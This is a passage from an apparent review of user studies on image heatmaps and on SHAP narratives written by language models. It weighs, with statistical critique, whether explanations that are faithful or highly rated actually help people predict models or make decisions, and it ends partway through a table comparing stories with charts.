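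The explanations didn't help people sort good advice from bad either. When a student had first disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. The study had too few people to rule out a modest benefit. In the larger follow-up, participants rated the heatmaps 3.43 out of 5 for clarity, compared with 4.42 for a plain list of the AI's probabilities. The results repeat the finding that heatmaps add little, but they are only weak evidence about what happens when people rate an explanation highly, because these heatmaps weren't rated especially well.

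Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) found a small difference in the opposite direction in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs of skin conditions, using a model that listed the features it had detected, such as scale or plaque. Those who also saw heatmaps were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75% of the time for those who didn't. With 120 diagnoses in total, the difference amounts to about four answers and wasn't significant.

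*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reuses both tasks from *HIVE* to compare GradCAM with three newer methods that explain a bird's label in terms of the bird's parts. Its 33 participants gave 99 answers per method on each task, so two methods would have to differ by about 14 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. As in *HIVE*, every group saw explanations, so the study can rank the methods but can't show that any of them is useful.

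Chu and colleagues held the prediction fixed and made the heatmap worse, which none of these newer experiments does. Researchers have cited the Chu comparison far more often than they have repeated it at a scale that would settle the question.

### Is the heatmap just a bad format?

A defender of explanations could accept these results but blame the heatmaps. A heatmap shows which parts of an image a classifier relied on, but not how it used them. The heatmaps in the age experiment didn't even show whether a wrinkle had raised or lowered the estimate. They were also made with integrated gradients, a method Nguyen and colleagues dropped after a pilot study because its heatmaps were too noisy to be useful.

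The age experiment itself gives some support for this. Three groups guessed without seeing the model's estimate. Heatmaps alone made no significant difference to two of them. The third group saw a page of sample heatmaps beforehand and then, with every photograph, a written reminder that the important regions were the eyes and any lines on the face. That group's error fell by 1.2 years. A sentence of general advice seems to have helped more than a new heatmap for every face, although the intervals for the groups overlap.

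The broadest evidence comes from *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies. Of the 25 that compared plain heatmaps with enhanced heatmaps or other explanations, 76% found the plain heatmap worse in some respect. This figure probably overstates the plain heatmap's weaknesses, because researchers often run such studies to show that a new method beats it.

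But changing the format doesn't reliably solve the problem. Prototypes did no better than heatmaps in *HIVE*. Showing people similar photographs helped them with ImageNet but hurt them with the mixture of real and altered dog images. Paragraphs failed on the visual puzzles, as heatmaps did. Furby and colleagues also had 104 people play blackjack with a model that listed what it had recognised in the cards. The lists made people agree with the model more but didn't make them significantly more accurate.

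Heatmaps sometimes work very well. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), workers at a Siemens factory checked 200 pictures of electronic products for defects. All of them saw an AI's quality score and a picture of a faultless product, and half also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faulty and faultless products, was 88.6% without the heatmap and 96.3% with it. The workers with heatmaps followed more of the AI's right advice and overruled 96.9% of its wrong advice, compared with 86.4% for the others, so they weren't simply following the AI more often. Radiologists looking for lung lesions gained less, 4.7 percentage points.

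People needed different help in the factory and in the age experiment. A worker who knows where to look can compare that spot with the faultless product and see whether a part is missing. Someone guessing an age already knows to look around the eyes. Müller suggests that they struggle to turn wrinkles into a number, and a heatmap doesn't help with that. Across the review, heatmaps tended to help when the task depended on knowing where something was, and rarely helped when people only had to classify a picture they could see in full.

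*Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2024) questions whether classifying a fully visible picture is a fair test of heatmaps. In its study, people identified pictures from only the parts a method had marked as important. GradCAM's selections were easy to recognise for rooms and landscapes but not for single objects, and with another method, XRAI, it was the other way round. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which proposes a new way of dividing the picture into regions, uses a similar test with 43 people. Such tests are a good way to check whether a heatmap is legible. But someone who has to act on a prediction normally has the whole picture, so even a legible heatmap may show them nothing they can't already see.

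The format objection is partly right. It explains why heatmaps failed in the age experiment, and it limits what that failure can show about explanation quality. If people don't need to know where to look, a well-placed heatmap is no more useful than a badly placed one. When they do need to know, placement can matter a great deal. Müller cites an experiment on visual quality control, with simulated explanations, in which misplaced highlights left people worse off than no highlights.

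## Heatmaps and people's ability to predict the model

Most people in those experiments had to identify a fact about the world, such as an age or a breed of dog. A heatmap describes the model, so a fairer test may be whether it helps people predict what the model will do. Someone who learns that a classifier identifies wolves by the snow in the picture can predict many of its mistakes without getting any better at recognising wolves.

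In an early test, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) showed 50 online participants pictures with heatmaps and asked which of two concepts mattered more to a model. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Whenever one of the two heatmap methods pointed people to the right concept, the other pointed them to the wrong one.

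### What people learn from heatmaps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, gave people more of a chance to learn. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed data from the 723 who passed their checks on attention and understanding. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new pictures. Most participants also saw a heatmap with every picture they studied. Nobody saw heatmaps during the tests, so the heatmaps couldn't reveal the answers and people had to find a rule that applied to new pictures.

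Each person did one of three tasks. In the husky task, the model used the background to tell huskies from wolves, like the one Ribeiro and colleagues had built. In the leaf task, the model sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. In the fox task, a standard ImageNet classifier labeled pictures of kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confuses. For the huskies and foxes, Colin and colleagues chose pictures so that the model was wrong on half of them, so anyone who just named the animal would have predicted the model's answers no better than by guessing.

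About 30 people in each task saw no heatmaps, and their accuracy is the baseline for the usefulness score:

usefulness score = accuracy after studying with heatmaps / accuracy after studying without them

In the husky task, people who had studied GradCAM heatmaps predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the model's outputs in the three tests, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for people without heatmaps. The ratios between the two groups are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34. Colin and colleagues combine these into one score by taking the area under the curve, which gives 1.34, about the same as the average. A score of 1 means that the heatmaps made no difference. Scores in bold in the table were significantly better than the baseline.

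| Heatmap shown while studying | Huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

(Occlusion covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how much the output changes. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several slightly noisy copies of the picture.)

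In the husky task, GradCAM raised people's average accuracy over the three tests from 61.6% to 82.5%, more than half of the possible improvement. The gains in the leaf task look smaller partly because the score is a ratio and people did better there without help. SmoothGrad raised accuracy in the leaf task from 75.2% to 85.0%, or 40% of the possible improvement. In the husky task, it achieved 32% of the possible improvement but had a higher score.

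The best method also depended on the task. The plain gradient was one of the two least useful methods for huskies and one of the two most useful for leaves. Colin and colleagues suspect the reason is the size of the features. The husky model relied on broad areas of background, which a plain gradient breaks up into speckles. The leaf model seemed to rely on veins and edges, which GradCAM's broad blobs cover up. This explanation seems plausible to me for these two tasks, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

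In the fox task, no heatmap helped people predict the model. With about 630 predictions per group, the 95% interval for a difference in accuracy extends at least 5 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it would not have missed one close to the size of the gain in the husky task.

The maps made without the model mark whatever stands out in a picture. Compared with people who had no heatmap, people who studied with these maps scored 3 and 4 percentage points lower in two of the tasks and 2 points higher in the leaf task. The two deficits are well within what chance could produce, so they are weak evidence for Colin and colleagues' conclusion, which Müller repeats in her review, that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

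### Faithfulness scores and usefulness

Colin and colleagues also used a deletion test to measure how faithful each method's heatmaps were, and found that the more faithful heatmaps were not more useful. For huskies and leaves, the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure. Two other faithfulness scores predicted usefulness no better. Colin and colleagues describe the relationship between faithfulness and usefulness as weak and perhaps negative, and warn that focusing too much on faithfulness may reduce usefulness.

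I would not lean on the negative part.

Each task compared only six methods, and with six points a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant. The methods' heatmaps also look different. Among the husky heatmaps, the visually simpler ones were more useful, so a faithful heatmap may have been less useful because it was hard to read.

The scores may also measure faithfulness badly, in which case they could fail to predict usefulness even if faithfulness matters a lot. The results of deletion tests depend on how the researcher alters the picture. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, reports that they also depend on whether the researcher tracks the model's confidence in its own prediction or in the true answer.

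Colin and colleagues had a different explanation for the results in the fox task, which is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model but not which features of those parts mattered. If it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know whether the model uses ear length, shape or colour. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Similarity was high for every method in the fox task, between 0.38 and 0.41, and mostly lower in the other two tasks. They suggest that heatmaps stop helping above some level of similarity, however faithful they are.

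One of their own results doesn't fit this idea, because the integrated gradients heatmaps helped on the leaves even though the regions they highlighted had a similarity of 0.41, as high as any in the fox task. A later experiment also gives the idea little support. *CRAFT* (2022) introduces a method that finds recurring visual features inside a network and illustrates each with cropped pictures. These give people some information about what the network detects, which heatmaps lack. In the same three tasks, the method beat every heatmap on huskies and leaves but, like the heatmaps, didn't beat the baseline on foxes. The foxes may be too hard to learn from 15 examples.

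### Making heatmaps less faithful in steps

Baer and colleagues avoided both the unreliable scores and the differences in appearance by setting the faithfulness of their heatmaps themselves. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve was a random wiggle with one added feature, a peak for class A or a valley for class B, which took up 15% of the curve's length. The wiggle had its own peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people needed the heatmap to find the added feature. The heatmap marked a place on the curve without showing whether to look for a peak or a valley, so it didn't reveal the class.

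Participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves and learned after each one whether they were right. They then predicted 20 more without feedback, still with heatmaps. Each person saw heatmaps at one level of faithfulness throughout.

| Share of the highlighting in the right place | Correct predictions | Standard deviation | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 of 51 |
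| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. People with fully faithful heatmaps did about 15 points better than people in the two lowest groups, so faithfulness clearly mattered. It is less clear how much each step in faithfulness mattered. Baer and colleagues tested each step for a drop in accuracy and tested whether they could rule out a drop of 10 points or more.

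| Step | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Their conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | −6.6 | −14.8 to +1.7 | Inconclusive |
| 85% to 70% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | Meaningful drop |
| 70% to 55% | −1.9 | −7.0 to +3.2 | No meaningful difference |

The step from 100% to 85% may have lowered people's accuracy by anywhere from zero to almost 15 points. This comparison had too little statistical power because people in the top group varied more than Baer and colleagues had planned for. That is unfortunate, because they think differences as large as this step are plausible between real heatmap methods. For the step from 85% to 70%, a "meaningful" drop means only that accuracy fell and that a fall of 10 points is possible, although the best estimate is 8.

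Only the last step gives positive evidence that a difference in faithfulness didn't matter, and people with 70% heatmaps were already close to guessing, so they had little accuracy left to lose. Baer and colleagues see a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further losses of faithfulness make no difference. The results fit about as well with a steady decline in accuracy that stops once people are guessing.

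### The people whom perfect heatmaps didn't help

In the top group, few of the 51 people scored close to the 69% average. Twenty-three predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, which someone guessing would do about once in 170 attempts, while many of the others stayed near 50%. In the two lowest groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Less faithful heatmaps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than making everyone a little worse at it.

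Nobody knows why so many people failed with perfect heatmaps. They still had to discover that the shape under the highlighting mattered, and some may never have looked at it. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across all four groups described only the heatmap, saying, for example, that the AI focused on the hot areas.

Even people who predicted the AI well didn't always understand it. Of the 23 high scorers in the top group, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the curve, and 2 reported no pattern. Some high scorers may have learned to respond to the right shapes without being able to describe them. In the 85% group, 9 of the 17 people who named the right rule still got fewer than 16 predictions right.

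People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to how well they understood the AI. With fully faithful heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% faithfulness, 40% still agreed, and at 55% faithfulness, 37% did, although hardly anyone in those two groups could predict the AI or name its rule.

Baer and colleagues asked for five such ratings, and in the top group their correlations with accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, most were near zero. This is unsurprising for the two lowest groups, because there was little real difference in accuracy between people. Their standard deviations were 13.1 and 12.5 points, and guessing would have produced about 11. The 85% group is more informative, because some people in it did well and others didn't, yet most of their ratings were still almost unrelated to their accuracy.

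Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment measures the effect of faithfulness but not how much any one heatmap helped compared with having none. People without heatmaps would probably have scored close to 50%, because the wiggles hid the feature so well. If so, the fully faithful heatmaps raised scores by almost 20 points, and the 55% ones barely raised them.

### Three ways to choose the best heatmap

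A developer could look for the best heatmap method by asking users what they think, testing what users can do, or computing automatic scores. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) used all three approaches on the same heatmaps, which came from GradCAM, LIME and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive gradients and produces something like a line drawing of the important edges.

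The 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology. In each of 12 rounds, they saw three pictures with heatmaps, all from one ImageNet class. They estimated what percentage of that class the classifier gets right, and then judged which of six further pictures it would label correctly.

| Measure | GradCAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the heatmaps (1–5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
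| Trust in the heatmaps (1–5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Error in the estimated percentage (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Automatic scores on which it came first | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

The ratings did not differ between the methods. People estimated the classifier's accuracy best with GradCAM, while guided backpropagation did best on most of the automatic scores. Before collecting the data, Kares and colleagues predicted that guided backpropagation would also do best with people.

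The disagreement is real but small. GradCAM led by 2 or 3 points in a task where everyone was off by about 20, and on single pictures it was significantly better only than LIME. Some of its lead may also come from presentation. Kares and colleagues drew the GradCAM colours over the photograph, while the LIME version showed the photograph only faintly and guided backpropagation didn't show it at all, though the original was always displayed above. The automatic scores also disagree with each other. Of the three that measure faithfulness, guided backpropagation scored best on two and GradCAM on the third. Since everyone saw heatmaps, the experiment can't show whether any of the three methods was better than no heatmap.

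Kares and colleagues also tested whether people's estimates were better for classes whose heatmaps had better scores. For two of the seven scores, all the significant results went in the expected direction. These were the deletion test and the score for how much of the heatmap falls inside a box around the object. For some heatmap methods, better scores on several other measures went with worse estimates. Both sets of results are weak evidence because they come from 21 analyses, each based on only 12 classes. A class whose heatmaps score well may also be easier to judge for some other reason.

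### From predicting the model to making decisions

Few people need to predict a model's output for its own sake. Researchers test prediction because they expect explanations that help people predict the model to also help them make real decisions. Buçinca and colleagues checked this with their photographs of meals, using lists of ingredients and sets of similar meals as explanations instead of heatmaps.

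Besides the 102 people who judged the meals for themselves, 183 others predicted what the simulated AI would decide. These participants saw the explanation and were told how much fat the meal really contained. They predicted 64% of the AI's decisions correctly with either kind of explanation. They would have done better by ignoring the explanations and always giving the true answer, because the AI was right 75% of the time.

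The two explanations did equally well on the prediction test, but they differed in how well they helped people make their own decisions when the AI was wrong. In those cases, people who saw similar meals got 63% of the answers right, compared with 48% for those who saw ingredient lists. When the AI was right, the two explanations were about equally good.

People's preferences also differed between the two tasks. Of those predicting the AI, 62% preferred the similar meals, while 63% of those making decisions preferred the ingredient lists.

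Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. To predict an AI from an explanation, people have to study the explanation, and they found the similar meals easier to study. People making a decision can skip the explanation and accept the AI's recommendation. In a small follow-up that fits this account, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which forced them to pay attention. Eight preferred the similar meals, like the people in the prediction task.

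The experiment included only two kinds of explanation, so it can't establish how often a prediction test would mislead a developer. It does show that such a test can miss an important difference. The gains that Colin and colleagues found are therefore good evidence that heatmaps can teach people how a model behaves, but much weaker evidence that those people would make better decisions with the model's help.

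For prediction, the evidence supports the weakest of the three readings, that faithfulness is not sufficient for usefulness. Many of Baer and colleagues' participants were left guessing even with fully faithful heatmaps. But the same experiment counts against the claim that faithfulness and usefulness are uncorrelated, because large losses of faithfulness made people much worse at predicting the AI. The link is partial, depends on the task and the person, and may be too weak to notice across the range of faithfulness found among existing methods. The signs that the two are opposed come from comparisons between methods that also differ in how easy they are to read.

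## A test of narrative explanations with simulated readers

In May 2026, Lukassen and colleagues extended the question from heatmaps to the prose that language models write about SHAP values. They coined the term "Quality-Usefulness Gap" for explanations that score well but don't help. Their paper is the most direct test so far of whether highly rated narratives are useful, but it had no human participants.

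The researchers reused the household energy forecasts from their earlier study, this time for 60 weeks between September 2009 and November 2010. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a narrative about every forecast, 120 narratives in all. The same two models then acted as readers, with a prompt telling them they had a limited background in machine learning and statistics. For each forecast they answered a question, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a one-sentence reason. The five experiments produced 2,730 judgments.

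### The five experiments

In the first experiment, readers judged how far a forecast was from the true figure: less than 5%, 5 to 15% ("medium"), 15 to 30%, or more than 30%. Lukassen and colleagues call this forward simulation, although readers saw the model's output and estimated its error instead of predicting the output. With only the forecast and its nine features, readers were right 35.8% of the time. Accuracy was 38.3% when they also had the SHAP values, 39.2% when they had the model's past error figures instead, and 41.7% when they had both. With the narrative added to both, it was 39.2%.

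The second experiment repeated this task with a placebo. Some readers got the narrative for the week in question, some got a narrative about another week, and some got none.

For the third, the researchers altered the three features with the largest SHAP values, for example by raising an earlier week's consumption by 25% or moving the date by 13 weeks. They reran the forecasting model, and readers predicted whether its new output would be higher, lower or within 5% of the old one.

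The fourth tested learning. Readers studied five consecutive weeks with the true outcomes, with or without narratives, and then judged the size of the error for the sixth week, which never had a narrative.

In the fifth, readers had to spot abnormal inputs. The researchers replaced the household's recent consumption with figures that were far too low for cold weeks and far too high for warm ones, and produced new forecasts, SHAP values and narratives from them. Readers called each forecast "reliable" or "unreliable", and the prompt defined "unreliable" as having inputs that looked unusual or far from the training data. The right answer therefore depended on the inputs, not the forecast's accuracy. "Reliable" counted as correct for every forecast from normal inputs, even though some were badly wrong, one by 80%.

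The last column of the table shows the score for giving the commonest right answer every time.

| Experiment | Without narrative | With narrative | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Size of the error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 48.3% |
| 2. Size of the error, with placebo | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo 45.8%) | 48.3% |
| 3. Changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% | 46.7% |
| 4. Learning | 36.4% | 40.5% | 45.5% |
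| 5. Normal inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% | |
| 5. Abnormal inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% | |

The drop from 30% to 15% is the paper's most striking result. It was statistically significant, unlike any of the differences in the first four experiments.

### Were the tasks a fair test?

The forecast's error was "medium" in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a reader who always answered "medium" would have beaten every group in the first, second and fourth experiments. The prompt may partly explain this, because it included an instruction not to "default to a 'safe' middle-ground answer", and that answer was right about half the time.

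It is also unclear how much better any reader could have done. The readers saw the same features as the forecasting model, and a forecast's error is what remains after the model has used those features. A careful reader could still infer something about the error, for instance that an average error of about 20 kWh is a larger percentage of a low forecast than of a high one. Guo and colleagues recommend estimating the best achievable score before such a test, but Lukassen and colleagues didn't. If that score was close to 50%, even an excellent narrative could have added almost nothing.

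The small decline in the first experiment seems to come from formatting. Some replies had no readable confidence rating, and these usually had no valid answer either, so they counted as wrong. There were 13 of them among the 120 replies without a narrative and 38 among the 240 with one. If we leave them out, accuracy is 46.7% without the narrative and 46.5% with it.

The second experiment also shows how much these scores can change for reasons unrelated to the narratives. Two of its three conditions exactly repeated conditions from the first experiment, with the same weeks, prompt and narratives. Accuracy with the real narrative was 39.2% the first time and 47.9% the second, when every reply was readable. That gap of almost 9 points is larger than any effect of the narratives in the first four experiments.

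### What the null results leave open

Lukassen and colleagues report their effects as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a right answer with and without the narrative. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means the narrative doubled the odds. They adjust the ratios for some weeks being harder than others. The last column gives the probability, from their Bayesian analysis, that the effect was too small to matter.

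| Experiment | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Probability of a negligible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Size of the error | 0.83 | 0.5 to 1.5 | not reported |
| 2. Real narrative against none | 1.26 | 0.7 to 2.3 | 35% |
| 3. Changed inputs | 1.37 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 28% |
| 4. Learning | 1.86 | 0.8 to 4.6 | 13% |

(For the first experiment they calculated this probability only against readers who had the bare features, where it was also 35%.)

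None of these probabilities is close to the required 95%. In three of the four experiments, the best estimate is that the narratives helped a little. The learning experiment is the least informative, because some weeks were much harder than others and each set of five training weeks shared four weeks with the next. Its interval includes both a modest loss and a more than fourfold improvement in the odds.

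The paper is mostly careful to say that the experiments detected no benefit, and it acknowledges that a non-significant result doesn't establish the absence of one. But its conclusion says "They do not" in answer to whether good narratives are useful, which is a stronger claim than the intervals support.

### What the experiments say about quality

Nobody rated the 120 new narratives for quality. Even if they were about as good as those in the earlier study, the experiments can support only the weakest reading of the gap, that quality is not sufficient for usefulness. Lukassen and colleagues go further when they advise developers that quality scores "do not predict deployment utility". To test that claim, they would have needed to compare good narratives with worse ones.

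One small comparison tests whether explanations rated higher for quality are also more useful. In the earlier study, DeepSeek-R1's explanations averaged 4.66 out of 5 and GPT-4o's 4.29. If that difference mattered, readers should have done better with DeepSeek-R1's narratives. In the first four experiments, they didn't do significantly better with either writer's, and in the first two the difference leaned towards GPT-4o. This is weak evidence that such scores don't track usefulness, because it comes from only two writers, both rated highly.

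The precaution against leakage also left the narratives little to add. Readers already had the SHAP values and error figures that the narratives mostly restated, so the experiments measured what a paraphrase adds for a reader who has the original and can read it.

### Did the narratives raise confidence?

According to the paper's abstract, the narratives inflated confidence, and the placebo shows that this was caused by the presence of text, not its content. The evidence for both claims is weaker than the abstract suggests.

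In the first experiment, average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.33 with the bare features to 3.92 with the SHAP values, error figures and narrative added. Readers who had the SHAP values and error figures but no narrative were already at 3.81, and the narrative's further effect was not significant (p = .62). In the second experiment, average confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. The 0.14-point rise for the real narrative was significant (p = .002), and the rise for the placebo fell just short of significance (p = .051). The narratives didn't reliably change confidence in the other three experiments.

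The claim about content relies on the lack of a significant difference between the real and placebo narratives (p = .12), but the experiment could easily have been too small to detect a real difference. The two readers also responded differently. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose by 0.28 points with the real narrative and by 0.09 with the placebo, as one would expect if content mattered. GPT-4o's confidence didn't change with the real narrative and rose by 0.09 with the placebo. The averages for the two narratives are similar because they combine these two patterns.

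Another problem is that the placebo contained useful information. The narratives usually end with the model's typical error, and the past error figures are the same for every week. A narrative about a week in July would therefore give a correct error margin for a week in November. This margin was probably the most relevant part of the text for readers who had to estimate the size of an error.

In the experiment with changed inputs, however, readers' confidence was a somewhat better guide to their accuracy when they had the narrative. With the narrative, readers who rated their confidence 3 were right 24% of the time, and those who rated it 5 were right 71% of the time. Without the narrative, the figures were 41% and 56%.

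### Spotting abnormal inputs

Lukassen and colleagues describe the fall from 30% to 15% as false reassurance. They suggest that the narratives rationalised the abnormal inputs by describing misleading SHAP values as if they made sense. On this account, a reader who notices an odd figure stops worrying after reading a fluent reason for it.

The calculation below, which is not in the paper, checks this by applying signal detection to the paper's percentages. A hit means calling a forecast from abnormal inputs "unreliable", and a false alarm means calling a forecast from normal inputs "unreliable". A positive response bias (c) means leaning towards "reliable".

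| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without narrative | 30.0% | 5.0% | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| With narrative | 15.0% | 1.7% | 1.09 | 1.58 |

Readers who had the narrative raised fewer alarms, both correct and false. Their ability to tell abnormal inputs from normal ones hardly changed, but they became much more willing to answer "reliable".

The paper's own statistical model likewise estimates that the narratives cut the odds of an "unreliable" answer to about a third for both abnormal and normal inputs. The paper presents the significant interaction between narratives and abnormal inputs as a sign that narratives improve answers for normal inputs and worsen them for abnormal ones. But a general shift towards "reliable" would produce the same pattern, since that answer is right for normal inputs and wrong for abnormal ones. If the narratives had mainly explained away oddities,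 they should have reduced "unreliable" answers more where there were oddities to explain.

These estimates are rough because the false-alarm rates are based on only 6 false alarms in 120 judgments and 4 in 240. If the judgments are independent, the 95% interval for the change in d′ is the estimate plus or minus about 0.6, so the narratives may have affected discrimination somewhat. The change in response bias is clearer, at 0.50 plus or minus about 0.3.

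Nearly all of the effect also comes from one reader, DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 55% of the abnormal inputs without a narrative and 29% with one. Its d′ fell from 1.41 to 1.29. GPT-4o flagged only 5% without a narrative and 1% with one, so its rate had little room to fall.

The instructions to the writers may explain the shift. The writers had to explain why the model produced the forecast and "how much confidence can be placed in it". They got the model's overall error figures, which look respectable, but nothing about the normal range of the inputs. GPT-4o therefore had to comment on reliability for abnormal weeks, although as a reader it almost never noticed that they were abnormal. It would naturally call the forecast reasonably trustworthy, and that would make readers less suspicious of any forecast, whether or not they thought about the SHAP values. Telling the writers to look for unusual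 inputs might have had the opposite effect. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that their prompt may have been too narrow, but they didn't test another.

A shift in response bias can still do harm. Suppose that a utility checks 2,000 forecasts and that 100 of them come from a broken meter. At the rates in the table, readers without narratives would miss 70 of the bad forecasts and raise 95 false alarms. Readers with narratives would miss 85 and raise about 32. Overall accuracy would rise from 92% to 94%, so the narratives would seem useful if accuracy were the only measure. But the utility would be worse off if a missed bad forecast did more than about four times as much harm as a false alarm, as it would if a miss meant a blackout and a false alarm meant a phone call.

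The two effects need different remedies. Readers who can no longer tell good inputs from bad need better information, but readers who have only become too trusting can be given a reason to be suspicious. Lukassen and colleagues recommend a separate warning about unusual inputs, preferably shown before the narrative. In the abnormal cases in this experiment, the researchers set the previous week's consumption to about 20% below the lowest value on record or 20% above the highest, so a simple warning for any value outside the recorded range would have caught them all. The readers, who didn't have that range, caught at most 30%.

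### Two language models in place of people

The 2,730 judgments come from two simulated readers, and adding weeks or narratives would not add readers. How far the results apply to people depends on how well language models imitate people, which several groups have tested by repeating human experiments with language models.

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) used language models in place of people to repeat a study in which participants used explanations to judge whether a driver was over the alcohol limit or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. The best two of seven models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical conclusions. All seven did best on the questions about predicting the system's answer and worst on those about confidence. Lukassen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that simulated readers are weak at checking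 numbers, but the results give the clearest reason for caution about confidence ratings, and half of their own argument depends on such ratings.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) makes the most extensive comparison. It ran 14 models through adaptations of five human experiments on explanations and tested only whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people did. The average rank correlation was 0.65, and GPT-4o's was 0.62. DeepSeek-R1 was not tested. On the experiment closest to the ones here, about when to rely on an AI's advice, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.50, which with three conditions means it reversed one neighbouring pair.

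Kenny and colleagues also explain when the order should survive. Suppose a model's average score for explanation i differs from the human average by an error eᵢ. The model will rank two explanations correctly as long as

|eᵢ − eⱼ| < the difference between the two human averages

A model can therefore score both conditions far too high and still rank them correctly, provided it inflates both scores by about the same amount. If people's scores differ by 15 points between two conditions, the model can rank them correctly even when its inflation is quite uneven, but if they differ by 3, a small inconsistency can reverse the order. In the first four energy experiments, the narratives changed accuracy by between 2 and 5 points, and simulated readers are least dependable for differences this small. The 15-point fall in the fifth is more likely to happen with people too.

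The percentages from simulated readers may not match those from real people. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared simulated readers with 50 people in an experiment who saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the matter up. When the AI sounded certain about college mathematics, people relied on it 90% of the time, while the most accurate of the larger simulated readers did so 43% of the time. Over all 15 conditions, that reader's rates were off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of the differences between subject areas were less accurate than assuming no differences at all. Wang and Hu tested only open models and compared them with only one human experiment, but the energy experiments show a similar instability. Given the same abnormal inputs and no narrative, one simulated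 reader was suspicious 55% of the time and the other 5%, so we can't use either figure to estimate how suspicious a householder would be.

Language models can also have biases that people don't. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), GPT-4o showed such biases and didn't show the ones that people had, and the simulation led to different findings from the human experiment. Researchers who use simulated readers tend to recommend them for deciding which human experiments are worth running. *ConSim* (2025), which uses them to compare explanations on a large scale, describes its results as an approximation and a motivation for later studies with people.

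Lukassen and colleagues say that human experiments are the necessary next step. They think the gap is plausibly larger with people, who may be more easily swayed by fluent prose. It could just as well be smaller, because these two readers had written the narratives from the SHAP table and could understand the table without them, which most householders can't.

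## Written explanations tested on people

Written explanations should be most likely to help people who can't read the charts they would otherwise be given. Martens and colleagues compared prose with charts in one of four surveys on the stories that GPT-4 wrote about models' predictions.

### Stories and charts

In another of the surveys, 66 lay people read stories about predictions, such as a student failing mathematics, and said whether each story was a convincing interpretation of the prediction. They said yes 93.2% of the time. These participants never saw raw SHAP values, so the result does not compare the stories with them.

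Convincing people doesn't seem to take much knowledge of the model. In a third survey, 82 people looked at pictures that a classifier had mislabelled, such as a lighthouse it had labelled a missile. They wrote their own explanation of the mistake and then read one by GPT-4. For some explanations, GPT-4 had information about which part of the picture had affected the label. In the lighthouse picture, blurring a cloud had changed the classifier's answer, so GPT-4 suggested that the cloud looked like a missile's trail. Without that information, its explanation was a guess that the lighthouse's long shape had caused the mistake. People found the informed explanations at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases, and the guesses in 66.8%. They took an average of five seconds to judge an explanation.

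In the comparison with charts, 68 participants acted as bank employees reviewing a model's credit assessments. They answered four kinds of question, once with a story and once with a SHAP chart.

| Question | With a story | With a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changing two features affect the model's decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
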